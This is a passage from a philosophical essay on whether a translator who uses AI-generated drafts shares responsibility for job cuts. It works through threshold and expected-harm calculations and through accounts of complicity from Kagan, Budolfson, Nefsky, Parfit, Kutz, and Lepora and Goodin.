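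Even with an expected loss of 0.1 post, whether Judit should use the drafts depends on how that harm compares with the time she saves and any benefit to clients. Kagan assumes that a chicken suffers more than the shopper enjoys eating it, but we can't assume anything similar about translation. Suppose a dismissed translator would typically lose €20,000 before finding equally good work. The expected harm from her using the drafts would then be €2,000. That is hard to justify if the drafts spare her a few dull afternoons a year, but it may well be worth it if they let her keep up with her work while caring for a sick parent.

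### What Judit knows about her colleagues

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people are rarely as ignorant as Kagan's shopper. His main example is Richard, who sells paper T-shirts online. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month and has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 every month for many years. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month instead. A customer who knows all this can be nearly certain that their purchase won't be the one that takes sales past 18,000, so the expected effect of buying one shirt is close to zero, even though Kagan's method would put it at about one extra shirt.

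Budolfson calls the gap between normal sales and the threshold a "buffer", and he calls the spare stock that creates it "slack". He thinks real supply chains are full of slack. For instance, supermarkets throw meat away or sell it for dog food, and ranchers who see prices change often feed their cattle less instead of raising fewer. The buffers don't need to be large as long as they are reliable.

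The agency could easily have slack too. Suppose it does nothing until at least 60 of its 100 translators have adopted, because only then can it reorganise the work, and it then cuts ten posts at once. Judit's choice is decisive only if exactly 59 of the other 99 adopt. If each of them adopts independently with probability *p*, the chance of that is

C(99, 59) × *p*^59 × (1 − *p*)^40

where C(99, 59) is the number of ways of choosing 59 people out of 99.

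If *p* is 0.9, Judit should expect about 89 colleagues to adopt AI. The chance that exactly 59 do is less than two in a million billion, so she can ignore it. If *p* is 0.6, she should expect about 59 to adopt, and the chance of exactly 59 is 8.1%. In that case her own adoption would eliminate ten posts, so her expected effect is a loss of 0.81 posts, eight times the figure Kagan's method gave.

| The agency's rule | What Judit believes about the other 99 | Chance that she is decisive | Expected posts lost |
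|---|---|---|---|
| One post for every ten adopters | Every total is equally likely | 10% | 0.10 |
| One post for every ten adopters | Each adopts with probability 0.6 | 10% | 0.10 |
| One post for every ten adopters | Each adopts with probability 0.9 | 13% | 0.13 |
| Ten posts at 60 adopters | Every total is equally likely | 1% | 0.10 |
| Ten posts at 60 adopters | Each adopts with probability 0.6 | 8% | 0.81 |
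| Ten posts at 60 adopters | Each adopts with probability 0.9 | Effectively zero | Effectively zero |

The average effect is the total loss divided by the number of adopters. If 90 translators adopt and ten posts are lost, the average is 0.11 post each, but one more adopter causes no further loss because the agency is already well past its threshold. If exactly 60 adopt, the average is 0.17, but any one of them could have saved all ten posts by abstaining. The expected effect of Judit's choice depends instead on how likely she is to be exactly at the threshold. It is below the average if she has good reason to think the total will be nowhere near the threshold, and above it if she has good reason to think the total will be close. The two are equal, at 0.1 post, if she thinks every total from 0 to 99 is equally likely, which is in effect what Kagan assumes.

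Budolfson has shown that Kagan's calculation isn't generally valid. That doesn't mean Judit's use makes no difference, since slack can also raise her expected effect. Slack matters much less when thresholds are close together, because some threshold is then always nearby. If the agency cuts one post for every ten adopters, the expected loss is at least 0.1 of a post under every belief in the table.

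The near-zero result also requires Judit to be extremely confident about her colleagues. Suppose she is 90% sure that each of them will adopt the tool with probability 0.9, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 0.6. Her expected effect under the 60-adopter rule is then about 0.08 post, almost back to Kagan's result. Richard's customers can rely on many years of steady sales. Translators at an agency that has just bought an AI system have no such record, and their choices probably aren't independent, since colleagues influence one another. Budolfson thinks large markets have reliable buffers, but he concedes that voters in an election may not know enough about the candidates' lead for his kind of calculation. A new tool in an office of 100 people seems more like the election.

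Norcross, who made an argument like Kagan's about eating meat, replies that objections based on complicated supply chains don't refute the original calculations, and that even quite different figures could still justify changing one's behaviour. For example, if Judit's expected effect turned out to be 0.05 post instead of 0.1, it would still be large compared with a few dull afternoons.

#### When slack excuses the group as well

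Critics of consequentialism often object that each person can follow it correctly while everyone together produces a disaster. Chappell, in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), replies that if buffers excuse one person, they may also excuse, as a group, everyone who might have acted differently. Suppose 90 translators are going to adopt AI and only five of them, including Judit, could be talked out of it. Even if all five abstained, they would save no posts, because 85 adopters is still far more than 60. If 31 could be talked out of it, their abstaining together would bring the total down to 59 and save all ten posts, about a third of a post per person. But then Judit may no longer be entitled to assume that she is choosing alone.

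Budolfson observes that factory farmers could clear their customers' consciences by deliberately wasting more meat, creating enough slack that no single purchase affected production. The agency could do something similar. Suppose 90 translators are going to adopt, and the manager switches from cutting one post for every ten adopters to cutting ten posts once 60 have adopted. The agency now cuts ten posts instead of nine, yet no single translator could have saved a post by abstaining. If that makes their use of the drafts permissible, the manager has made it permissible by treating them worse. A strict consequentialist has to accept this, and would blame the manager for choosing the rule.

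#### Bringing the cuts forward

Judit might argue that adoption is rising anyway, so someone else will take the agency past the threshold soon after she would have. Nefsky discusses Budolfson's version of this argument, which is about emissions, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*. Budolfson argues that if your car journey pushes the atmosphere past some threshold, other people's emissions would have done so an imperceptible moment later, so not driving achieves essentially nothing.

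The argument is much weaker in an office. If two more translators start using AI every month, Judit's refusal delays the 60th adopter by about two weeks. Ten people then keep their jobs for two weeks longer, a total of five months' pay. If the agency instead cuts one post for every ten adopters and the other 99 translators eventually give in, Judit's refusal keeps the agency from cutting a tenth post for as long as she holds out.

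### Harms without a clear threshold

All of this assumes that some definite number of adopters triggers the harm. Kagan also considers cases where there seems to be no such number. In one, a victim is wired to a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. Each switch increases the current too little for the victim to feel the change, but all 1,000 together cause terrible pain. Nobody seems to have even a small chance of making things worse, so there is no expected harm.

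Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. With no switches on, the victim would say he was not in pain. If each new setting felt the same as the one before, he would have to give the same answer every time, even with all 1,000 switches on. But by then he would obviously say he was in pain, so at least one switch must make a difference he can feel. Anyone who flips a switch therefore risks flipping one that makes the pain worse, and the reasoning about expected effects applies again.

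In a 2011 reply, Nefsky objected that this has the form of the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet if you keep going the heap disappears. According to Venkatesh's summary, she thinks that we have to confront the paradox, and that Kagan can't use it to prove that a sharp boundary must exist. Vance (2025) quotes her term "nontriggering cases" for cases in which no single act triggers the harm. Vance similarly holds that no individual torturer causes any harm, and that there is no fact about exactly when the pain gets worse.

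The dispute is still open. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) thinks Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but didn't show that Kagan's conclusion is false. He argues that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of collective harm. But the victim might not be able to perceive the threshold, and if only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing it may do no morally relevant harm.

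Most of this doesn't affect Judit, because jobs, unlike pain, come in whole numbers. The agency's manager may have no exact figure in mind, and may just feel one day that enough people are using the drafts, but she either dismisses someone or she doesn't. So if adoption leads to job losses at all, there must be thresholds at which a job is lost. Budolfson's objection still applies, since he accepts that thresholds exist and denies only that Judit is likely to be at one.

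Pay is different again. Suppose the agency cuts its €20 page rate by 2 cents for each translator who adopts AI, with no threshold. Nobody would notice the 2 cents a page lost to Judit's adoption, but the loss is real. If the 100 translators each do 1,500 pages a year, her adoption costs them €3,000 a year in total. If all 100 adopt, the rate falls by €2.

The harms most like the torture machine are probably the dullness, pressure and loss of control that translators describe in their work. Each additional colleague who uses the drafts may tighten everyone's deadlines by a few minutes, which nobody can feel, but by the time 80 colleagues use them, the job has become miserable. If Nefsky is right, expected effects can't explain why any one of the 80 did something wrong. In her dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, she argues instead that an act can help to bring about a harm without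 making a difference to it.

#### The translator who uses one draft a month

Nefsky's later paper on climate change raises a different problem for judging acts by their expected effects. She compares Ms Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun on most Sundays and heats an indoor pool, with Ms Green, who lives very frugally but occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If the expected harm of a single drive is too small to outweigh the pleasure, Lavish does nothing wrong on any Sunday. If it is large enough, Green's rare trip is also wrong, provided it produces the same emissions and gives her the same pleasure. Nefsky finds both verdicts implausible.

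The same problem arises for a translator who uses an AI draft only for one tedious washing-machine manual a month and translates everything else from scratch. If using a draft for that manual does as much expected harm, and saves as much tedium, as each draft that a heavy user accepts, the two translators' individual choices must be judged the same way. A consequentialist can reply that the heavy user does far more harm over a year and has far more reason to change. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why many people would call the occasional manual perfectly all right rather than slightly wrong.

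### If Judit refuses, someone else will do it

Sometimes refusing doesn't even reduce the number of people using AI, because the work goes to somebody else who uses it. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover describes a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly says that someone else will do it if he doesn't. According to Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover defends the consequentialist view that only the consequences matter in such cases. On this view, if the consequences are the same either way, the scientist has no reason based on the weapons themselves to turn down the job.

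Replacement works differently from slack. Judit's chance of causing a post to be cut was small because the total was unlikely to be exactly at a threshold. The weapons scientist's work may have enormous effects, but his refusal wouldn't prevent them. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption and uses a similar example from Bernard Williams, in which a chemist named George is offered a weapons job. If another scientist would certainly take the job in his place and do equivalent work, George's acceptance has an expected effect of zero, however terrible the weapons are. Under Kagan's method, high stakes therefore don't give George a reason to refuse.

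Complete replacement is rarer than people suppose. If there is a 90% chance that someone else would use AI in exactly the same way instead, Judit's refusal prevents an expected loss of 0.01 posts rather than 0.1. Venkatesh makes a similar adjustment for climate change. When emissions permits are tradable, a person who emits a tonne less frees permits for somebody else, so total emissions probably still fall, but by less than a tonne.

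The person who takes the work instead can also do more harm. Venkatesh mentions that George's rival might pursue even more dangerous research. If a careful translator refuses a post-editing job, the client may hire a careless one at a lower rate, which hurts readers and the next translator who negotiates with that client. Refusing could then make things slightly worse for the profession.

Inside the agency, replacement depends on what Judit's manager can do. If her colleagues already work full days with the drafts, nobody is free to produce the extra pages she would have produced, and her slower work helps to keep a post open. But the manager could dismiss her and hire someone who uses the drafts. Her refusal would then leave the number of jobs unchanged. She alone would be worse off, and a translator who accepts AI would gain a salary.

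Her manager can make the same excuse. If the agency didn't use AI, cheaper rivals might take its contracts, and the rivals' managers could defend their own use of AI in the same way. Venkatesh finds this pattern in Iris Marion Young's account of the clothing industry, where factories that treated workers better would lose orders to harsher competitors. Everyone in the chain may be right that they can't change the outcome alone, but the workers still suffer. Venkatesh is sympathetic to consequentialism but concludes that it may need revising, and that the solution may have to be political and collective.

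### What employers do with the extra pages

Consequentialism doesn't support the no-difference reply on its own. A consequentialist has to know what the employer will do when a worker gets through more pages. An agency with more orders than it can handle might accept more of them and keep everyone. Another might cut a post for every ten workers who adopt AI, or wait until 60 have adopted it and cut ten posts. A third may have already decided to halve its staff, whatever its workers do. Judit's expected effect is zero at the third agency and could be nearly a whole post at the second, though she does the same thing at both.

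The best evidence on how employers respond is the Danish comparison. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had no fewer staff than others up to the end of 2024, which suggests that few of them were cutting jobs in proportion to chatbot use. They might still cut jobs once use reaches a threshold they hadn't yet met. The agency with a threshold of 60 adopters, for example, would also show no effect at 50.

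### A freelancer, a junior employee and a department head

The no-difference reply is strongest for the freelancer deciding whether to accept a post-editing job, because the client can usually find another translator the same day. Someone with rare skills, such as translating patents from Hungarian into Icelandic, is harder to replace. Her refusal might persuade the client to pay for human translation, or to use a chatbot without checking its output.

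The reply is weaker if she uses AI to take on more ordinary jobs. Suppose demand is fixed and she finishes 10% more pages a month. Those pages would have gone to other freelancers, so she takes income from them directly, whether or not any threshold is reached. If she took the saved time off instead, her colleagues would lose nothing. She would take just as much from them by working longer hours, which most people don't consider wrong, and the trade as a whole still earns the same. But she can't say that her use of AI makes no difference to anybody.

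A junior employee usually has the least influence. One of 100 juniors at a large firm is in roughly Judit's position, with even less say over the work and a greater risk of dismissal for being slow. But employers often test a tool on a few people first. Suppose the agency gives the drafts to five juniors for three months, and will cancel next year's two trainee posts if at least three of them keep using the drafts. If each of the other four is equally likely to keep using them or stop, there is a 37.5% chance that exactly two keep using them, which makes the fifth junior's choice decisive. By continuing, the fifth junior would eliminate an expected 0.75 of a trainee post. The people harmed would be those the agency never hires, as in the American payroll data.

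The junior may not know that anyone is using the trial in this way, which affects how much we can blame them but not the size of the effect. A junior who does know has one of the strongest reasons of any ordinary worker to abstain because of the difference it would make, although refusing might also harm them more at that stage of a career.

A department head can hardly claim that her choice makes no difference when she decides how her staff will work. If she makes the drafts the default, she might raise the probability that each of 100 translators adopts them from 0.3 to 0.9. If the agency cuts one post for every ten adopters, her decision eliminates about six posts. If the agency instead cuts ten posts once there are 60 adopters, those ten posts would almost certainly have survived without her decision and will almost certainly be lost because of it. Bowman's defence of ordinary users doesn't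 cover her either, because he counts enabling the widespread deployment of AI among the acts that do give the industry power.

*Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) argues that our reasons to contribute to a shared effort should be proportional in strength to the expected benefit, even for people who aren't consequentialists. By that standard, the department head has a far stronger reason to hold back than any of her translators. Her best defence is that the directors would replace her with someone who would introduce the drafts anyway. But to rely on it, she needs to believe that her successor would make the same choices on everything she controls, including whether to share out the saved time, look for new clients before cutting posts, or keep hiring trainees. If she could protect even one post that her successor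 would cut, her choice makes a difference.

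## Can taking part be wrong even if it makes no difference?

Suppose Judit's friend in accounts tells her that 90 of Judit's colleagues use the drafts and none of them will stop. The agency will cut ten posts because at least 60 translators have adopted the drafts. Ten people will lose their jobs whatever Judit does now, so the factual half of the no-difference reply is true. The objector has to attack the moral half, which holds that a harm can't make an act wrong if the harm would be the same without it.

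The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example that makes this moral claim look implausible. In it, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that Parfit would have died anyway. If that excuses both of them, neither man's part in his death was wrong. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the gunmen's excuse, and some of their explanations don't apply to Judit's case.

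### Parfit's torturers, and why he changed his mind

Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone makes no difference. His most famous case is the Harmless Torturers. Each of a thousand torturers used to give one victim a thousand tiny increases in current. Now each presses a button that gives all thousand victims one tiny increase. The victims end up in the same agony, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. If we can't object to the effects of each torturer's act, Parfit concluded, "we must appeal to what the torturers together do" (quoted in the New Statesman).

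By this standard Judit acts wrongly if she uses the drafts, assuming it is wrong for the translators together to cause ten colleagues to lose their jobs. But it is hard to decide who belongs to the set. Sixty adopters would have been enough, so it isn't obvious why the 91st should count. Including everyone who opens a draft would include a translator who opened one by mistake, while including only people whose acts have some effect might exclude Judit.

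Parfit came to think he had been wrong. In *What We Together Do*, a draft he marked as very rough, Parfit (1988) explains the case of the gunmen without mentioning what they do together. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think his shot would kill, so each is to blame in the ordinary way for attempted murder. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would, and that was wrong. But if there was no agreement and each was certain that the other would shoot, the effects of either shot give no reason to object to it, and any blame depends on why the gunman fired.

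Judit is like the gunman who is certain what the others will do and has made no agreement with them, so on Parfit's later view the ten posts give her no reason to refuse. If there were even a slight chance that enough of her colleagues would stop, and refusing were no burden to her, she ought to refuse, because refusing couldn't make things worse and might help. But she would lose the time the drafts save. Parfit notes that a small burden of this kind changes the case, since someone who refuses alone bears it for nothing and so makes the outcome slightly worse.

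Parfit still condemned the torturers. He thought that pain can get worse by too little to notice, and that a tiny harm to each of a thousand people adds up to a serious one. To test this, he imagined a torturer's innocent nephew who tries the machine on a holiday, when nobody else is working. Many people think the nephew does nothing wrong, which would mean that the torturers' acts are wrong on working days only because they act together. Parfit disagreed. Suppose the nephew finds the machine already turned halfway up, and his uncle says that lightning did it. It can't matter to the victims, or to the objection, whether lightning or other torturers did it.

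The same reasoning applies to an agency that takes 2 cents off its page rate for every adopter. Judit's use then costs her colleagues money, so the objector doesn't need to appeal to what the translators do together. The case of the ten posts is harder, because the agency has already passed its threshold and one more adopter makes no difference.

### Does a worker who wants to finish a task join in anything?

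Under the Complicity Principle in Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000), people are accountable for a wrong others do, or a harm others cause, if they intentionally take part in it. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* quotes him as adding "independently of the actual difference I make", and describes his example of the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. A bomber crew member may have had no effect on the number of dead, but there would be something wrong with him if he said he therefore didn't care what had happened.

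In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Katz (2023) explains that, for Kutz, joining in requires people to have roughly the same goal in mind and each to voluntarily do something that aims to contribute to it. They don't have to want the goal, so a crew member who opposes the raid but loads the bombs because he fears a dishonourable discharge still joins in.

A freelance translator who uses a chatbot to finish a lease on time doesn't meet these conditions. Thousands of other translators may be doing the same thing, but she isn't doing it with them, just as strangers on a train to Chicago aren't travelling together. Katz similarly argues that someone who buys a dress from a chain that uses slave labour wants a dress, and shares no plan with the chain or its other customers.

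Judit's case is different because she is an employee. She and her colleagues do share the goal of getting the agency's documents translated, and she contributes by correcting drafts. Katz reads Kutz as holding a company's employees partly responsible for the foreseeable harm their common business does. So Judit could be accountable for the ten posts even though she only wants to finish a washing-machine manual.

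This is just as true if the objector refuses the drafts. The pages she translates from scratch also go to the agency's clients and serve the common goal. She would have to resign to stop taking part. She could reply that the relevant project is narrower, and that she should stay out of only the agency's switch to AI. That reply is reasonable if her manager has announced the switch and asked for volunteers, but much less convincing if the drafts simply appeared beside the text.

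Lawson (2013) would widen Kutz's principle so that people are to blame for a collective harm if they knowingly participate in it. The freelancer would then be to blame too, provided she knows the trend is harming her trade. But if intentions no longer decide who participates, the principle needs another test. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, examines a proposal by Wieland and van Oeveren that people participate whenever they add to whatever is causing the harm. In her example, the film spy Austin Powers, who can't swim, is wading in a canal when Dr Evil opens the locks to drown him. You get into the water to rescue him, raising its level by an amount too small to matter. The proposal absurdly implies that you have taken part in the drowning.

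Nefsky's objection to Kutz is a dilemma. Suppose Judit asks why she should refuse the drafts when it won't save anyone's job, and a friend answers that she would be doing her part to protect her colleagues. If doing her part means helping them, the friend must first show that refusing helps, which Judit doubts. If it only means expressing solidarity, Judit could do that by wearing a union badge while still using the drafts. Nefsky concludes that any good account must explain how one person's act can be useful. Reasons based on participation may add to that explanation but can't replace it.

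### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own explanation, in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), is that an act can help even if it doesn't change the result. *What Is the Point of Helping?* quotes the assumption she rejects, that "helping to bring about an outcome requires making a difference". An example from Parfit shows why. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for ten thousand men dying of thirst in the desert. Each pint gives each man only one extra drop, too little for him to feel, yet it would be odd to say that nobody who poured in a pint helped.

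Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, doesn't think that every causal contribution helps. She distinguishes "causal contributions that make progress and those that don't". In one of her later examples, a vending machine sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Two starving hikers have no money, but three walkers have a $5 note, a $10 note and a quarter. The two notes buy three bars. Adding the quarter brings the total to $15.25, which still buys only three, so the quarter would be part of the payment but can't help the hikers.

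According to the 2017 paper, your act can help to bring about a result only if, when you act, the result might still not happen partly because there are too few acts of that kind. Nefsky later calls a case open if the result still depends on what people do, and closed if the result is already settled.

When the agency first bought its AI system, the case was open. Perhaps 50 translators had started using the drafts, and the ten posts depended on what the undecided others did. If Judit had adopted then, she would have helped cause the cuts, even if enough colleagues joined later that the posts would have been lost without her. Once 90 colleagues have adopted for good, the case is closed, and her use contributes no more to the cuts than the quarter does to the hikers' lunch. The case is also closed at an agency whose directors have already decided to halve the staff. So on this view early adopters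 need a justification that late adopters may not. That seems right, but it is uncomfortable for the objector, because most people now deciding whether to use AI are late adopters.

Nefsky thinks that even in a closed case, when the full pain is inevitable, the last Harmless Torturer has some reason not to turn the dial. But she treats that as a separate question, about why we shouldn't involve ourselves in harms we can't prevent.

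The best objection to her account is that helping may not matter if it changes nothing. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015) grants that every vote for a winning candidate contributes to the victory, however large the majority, but doubts that this contribution has any moral importance. If Judit's refusal was real progress towards saving the ten posts, but all ten were cut anyway, none of the people who lost their jobs is better off because she refused.

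The objection is less damaging while the result is undecided, because Judit's refusal then has some chance of making a difference. But then it isn't clear how much the idea of helping adds. It adds most for harms with no clear threshold, such as growing pressure and dullness.

### What if everyone did that?

Most people answer the no-difference reply more simply, by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. If every translator took the drafts, the agency would cut ten posts, so no translator should take them. This argument resembles Kant's demand that you act only on a principle you could want everyone to follow, and it applies whether the case is open or closed.

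The answer depends on how we describe what Judit is doing. Everyone using AI whenever it is quicker might ruin the trade, but everyone using it only on days when a sick parent needs them wouldn't. De Fine Licht similarly argues that the verdict on universities changes if their policy is to allow AI while teaching students to use it responsibly and pressing its makers to treat their workers better. Almost any job fails a crude version of the test, since everyone would starve if everyone became a translator.

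Parfit objected that "it can be disastrous to ignore what other people will in fact do". Suppose Judit and one colleague share a client who insists on a consistent style. The client pays each of them €20 a page if both translate from scratch, and €12 if both correct drafts. If they work differently, the manual's style is inconsistent and the client leaves. If Judit asks what would happen if everyone used the drafts, she will conclude that she should translate from scratch, because €20 is better than €12. But if her colleague has already begun correcting drafts and won't stop, they will both lose the client if Judit translates from scratch.

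The question is more useful for identifying free riders. Suppose the agency's translators have agreed not to use the drafts, so that it has to keep paying the full rate, and Judit secretly uses them to earn more. Her plan works only because the others keep to the agreement, so she couldn't want them all to do the same. This seems unfair to them even if the agency never notices. But with 90 of her colleagues openly using the drafts, she is hardly taking advantage of anyone's restraint.

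### George the chemist

In 1973, Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who needs work to support his family but opposes the weapons he would be developing. If he refuses the job, someone without his scruples will take it. Williams objected that, under utilitarianism, George should take the job and his opposition is just one more item to add to the total. He thought that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that it attacks their integrity to require them to drop their deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that the best option.

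If Judit has spent 20 years defending human translation, she has the same kind of reason to refuse the drafts, even in a closed case. Katz mentions a similar idea from Kwame Appiah, who discusses institutions that sell their shares in wicked companies without expecting to influence them. On that view, owning the shares conflicts with what the institution claims to stand for.

But the argument from integrity depends on a person's own commitments. A colleague who has never cared about human translation, and sees the job as a way to pay for sailing, betrays no commitment by using the drafts. So integrity can explain why Judit may refuse, and perhaps why she should, but it doesn't show that adopters in general act wrongly. Critics also find it self-indulgent to refuse on principle when other people suffer as a result, as George's children might. This criticism is weaker in Judit's case if refusing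 only takes more of her own time.

Katz suggests a reason that doesn't depend on Judit's commitments. Knowingly contributing to a wrong, when you could avoid it without unreasonable sacrifice, may express disregard for its victims. Suppose Judit later meets one of the dismissed translators and says that she was very worried about the cuts and used the drafts every day. The translator might reasonably conclude that Judit hadn't been very worried. Katz regards this as closer to giving offence than to a clear moral wrong. He also considers a shopper who campaigns against sweatshops but still buys a dress made in one, and says only that she could show a little more respect by not buying it. This is a fairly weak reason for Judit to stop using the drafts, and she might show her colleagues more respect by giving a dismissed one a good reference.

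Whether Judit should feel guilty about the ten posts may also depend on what her colleagues knew. *Being implicated* describes a group who tip a solvent into a lake because a reliable source has told them it is harmless. Adam knows it is toxic but tips some in too. The fish die, as they would have without Adam's share. The paper argues that we can fairly resent Adam's recklessness but not blame him for the dead fish, because the others weren't culpable. By the same reasoning, if most of the 90 adopters didn't know that the agency would cut posts, Judit might owe her colleagues an apology for not caring, but she would have no reason to feel guilty about the cuts.

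### How complicit is each of them?

So far the question has been whether Judit is complicit at all. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin thought it more useful to ask how complicit a person is. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), a summary of their 2013 book, defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution must be at least potentially causal. People who carry out the wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a wrongdoer in their own right. People whose involvement couldn't have had any effect aren't complicit, though they may have behaved badly in some other way.

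The definition requires the agency to have done something wrong, not just something harmful. A firm that cuts jobs because orders have dried up harms the people it dismisses but doesn't necessarily wrong them. If the agency is only matching its rivals and gives generous notice, Judit may have no wrong to be complicit in. If it promised that the drafts wouldn't lead to job losses, or keeps all the savings while halving the page rate, the case that it acted wrongly is much stronger. An objector who relies on Lepora and Goodin therefore has more to prove than one who relies on Kutz, whose principle also covers harm.

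Their method grades blame by how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for contributing, how much they contribute, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, writes it as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

People's responsibility depends on whether they act voluntarily and whether they know, or should know, both that they are contributing to something and that it is wrong. Their contribution depends on how central their act is to the wrong, how close it is to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether they can reverse it, and whether they helped plan the wrong or only went along with it.

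Suppose the agency's cuts are wrong. The table compares the executive who orders them, a translator who freely adopts the drafts, and a translator who works from scratch but asks a chatbot to correct one clumsy sentence.

| | Executive who replaces a team | Translator who adopts freely | Translator who corrects one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Commits the wrong | Accomplice | Accomplice at most |
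| Responsibility | Full, if she could have decided otherwise | Full, if she knows what the drafts will lead to | Low, if she has no reason to connect the sentence with job cuts |
| Centrality | The cuts happen because she orders them | One of 91 adopters, when 60 would do | Saves a minute and adds no pages |
| Closeness | Nobody else has to decide anything | The executive still has to decide | As remote as a contribution can be |
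| Reversibility | Hard to reverse once people have left | She can stop next week, but can't restore the posts | Nothing to reverse |
| Shared purpose | The plan is hers | She wants to finish her work | None |

The executive isn't complicit in Lepora and Goodin's sense, because the wrong is her own, so their formula for accomplices doesn't apply to her. The others' blame can be worked out with made-up numbers. If the badness of the cuts is 100, full responsibility is 1 and the adopter's contribution is 0.01, her blame is 1. If the single sentence contributes nothing, that translator's blame is 0. If the adopter also wants a particular rival to lose his job, and that shared purpose has a value of 20, her blame rises to 21, though she corrects exactly the same drafts. Pressure from an employer lowers responsibility and so reduces both parts of the sum.

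The adopter may contribute something even when 60 others would have been enough. Katz defends this idea with the example of a vote. A motion needs three votes and gets four. No single vote was necessary, but each was a necessary part of some group of three that would have been sufficient, so it is natural to call each a cause of the result. Lepora and Goodin instead consider what might easily have happened. A back-up assassin who never fires still makes the killing more secure, because the first assassin might have missed. Judit makes the cuts more secure in the same way, because 31 of her colleagues might change their minds. With no real prospect of that, her contribution is almost nothing.

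Katz accepts that a tiny contribution gives only a weak reason to abstain. He points out that turning on a gas oven creates a very small risk of killing someone, yet nobody thinks cooking dinner is wrong. An accomplice needs to justify taking part, but may have a good justification.

Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply Lepora and Goodin's method to doctors at private fertility clinics that push unproven extra treatments. They argue that a complicit doctor owes some meaningful response, which could be to challenge the clinic, to play a smaller part, or to be open about the situation and justify staying while raising concerns. Even without contributing, a doctor who never offers the treatments but stays silent while colleagues do has some responsibility to act. If the same holds at the agency,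 Judit could use the drafts, argue hard against the cuts, and be easier to defend than a colleague who refuses to use them but says nothing.

### Does the argument prove too much?

If taking part in harmful practices is wrong, then owning a phone seems wrong too. De Fine Licht uses this objection against universities that restrict students' use of AI. Suppose a university has a strong moral reason for such restrictions, because AI companies exploit workers and damage the environment, and suppose it must act on reasons of that kind. Then it must also ban computers and servers, since producing their materials involves exploitation and environmental damage too. But it could hardly teach or do research without them. He concludes that the reasoning is flawed.

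His paper is about institutions and the rules they set for students, and the harms he considers don't include lost jobs. He argues that universities may face a real dilemma, because banning AI could leave their students worse prepared than others. A translator's choice is different because she bears most of the disadvantage of refusing AI herself, whereas a university's ban imposes it on thousands of students. He also replies that exploitation isn't essential to AI, since companies could pay their data workers properly. This reply doesn't address displacement, because a model built by well-paid staff on clean electricity would translate the washing-machine manual just as fast. The corresponding reply about jobs is that the employer could share out the time saved instead of cutting posts.

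The objection still applies to workers, and a version of it applies to tools Judit already uses. She types her own translations, work that people once paid typists to do. She probably also uses translation memory, software that reuses sentences from earlier jobs and lets clients pay less for repeated text. If using the drafts makes her complicit in displacement, using a word processor seems to have made her complicit years ago.

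The complicity objection survives this comparison because it applies only to people who take part without sufficient justification. Needing a phone to work and to reach your family is a justification, and almost no phone on sale has a spotless supply chain. The comparison does refute the stricter rule that you must never take part in anything harmful. But the objector now has to explain why the justification for the laptop doesn't apply equally to AI drafts.

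#### Degrees of involvement

Lepora and Goodin's method counts a contribution as smaller when more people contribute and when more choices have to follow before the wrong occurs. On both counts, buying a laptop involves Judit less than using the drafts would. She buys a laptop every few years, and many companies separate her from the mine. She would use the drafts every day, and only her manager's decision would have to follow before her colleagues lost their jobs.

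But contribution is only one of the factors they multiply. Forced labour in a mine is far worse than losing a job as a translator, so a tiny contribution to forced labour might deserve as much blame as a larger contribution to job cuts. The objector can't assume that being closer to a harm makes her more to blame for it. But because blame comes in degrees, nobody should treat the single corrected sentence like a year of corrected drafts.

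#### Available alternatives

Katz compares three shoppers who could buy a slave-made dress or a fair-trade one. If the dresses cost the same, it is wrong to buy the slave-made one. If the fair-trade dress costs three times as much and the shopper is struggling to support a family, buying the cheaper one may be fine. If a shopper can comfortably afford the more expensive fair-trade dress, Katz leans towards thinking she should buy it, but he isn't certain, because small personal sacrifices add up when so many purchases are slightly tainted.

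Judit can do her job without the AI drafts, but not without her laptop. She can translate from scratch, as she was trained to do and did until last month. This answers the objection better than degrees of involvement do, because it distinguishes the drafts from the laptop however we rank the harms. The strength of this answer depends on how much she would lose by refusing the drafts, though, and she would lose more as more translators adopt AI. If the agency shortens its deadlines until only people who use the drafts can meet them, she could lose her job by working from scratch.

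#### Special duties to one's own profession

The objector might also say that Judit owes translators something that she doesn't owe typists. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* proposes an alternative to Kutz's account, on which a person can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the organisation they work in. If a role can implicate people in what their organisation does, it might also give them duties to others in the same role.

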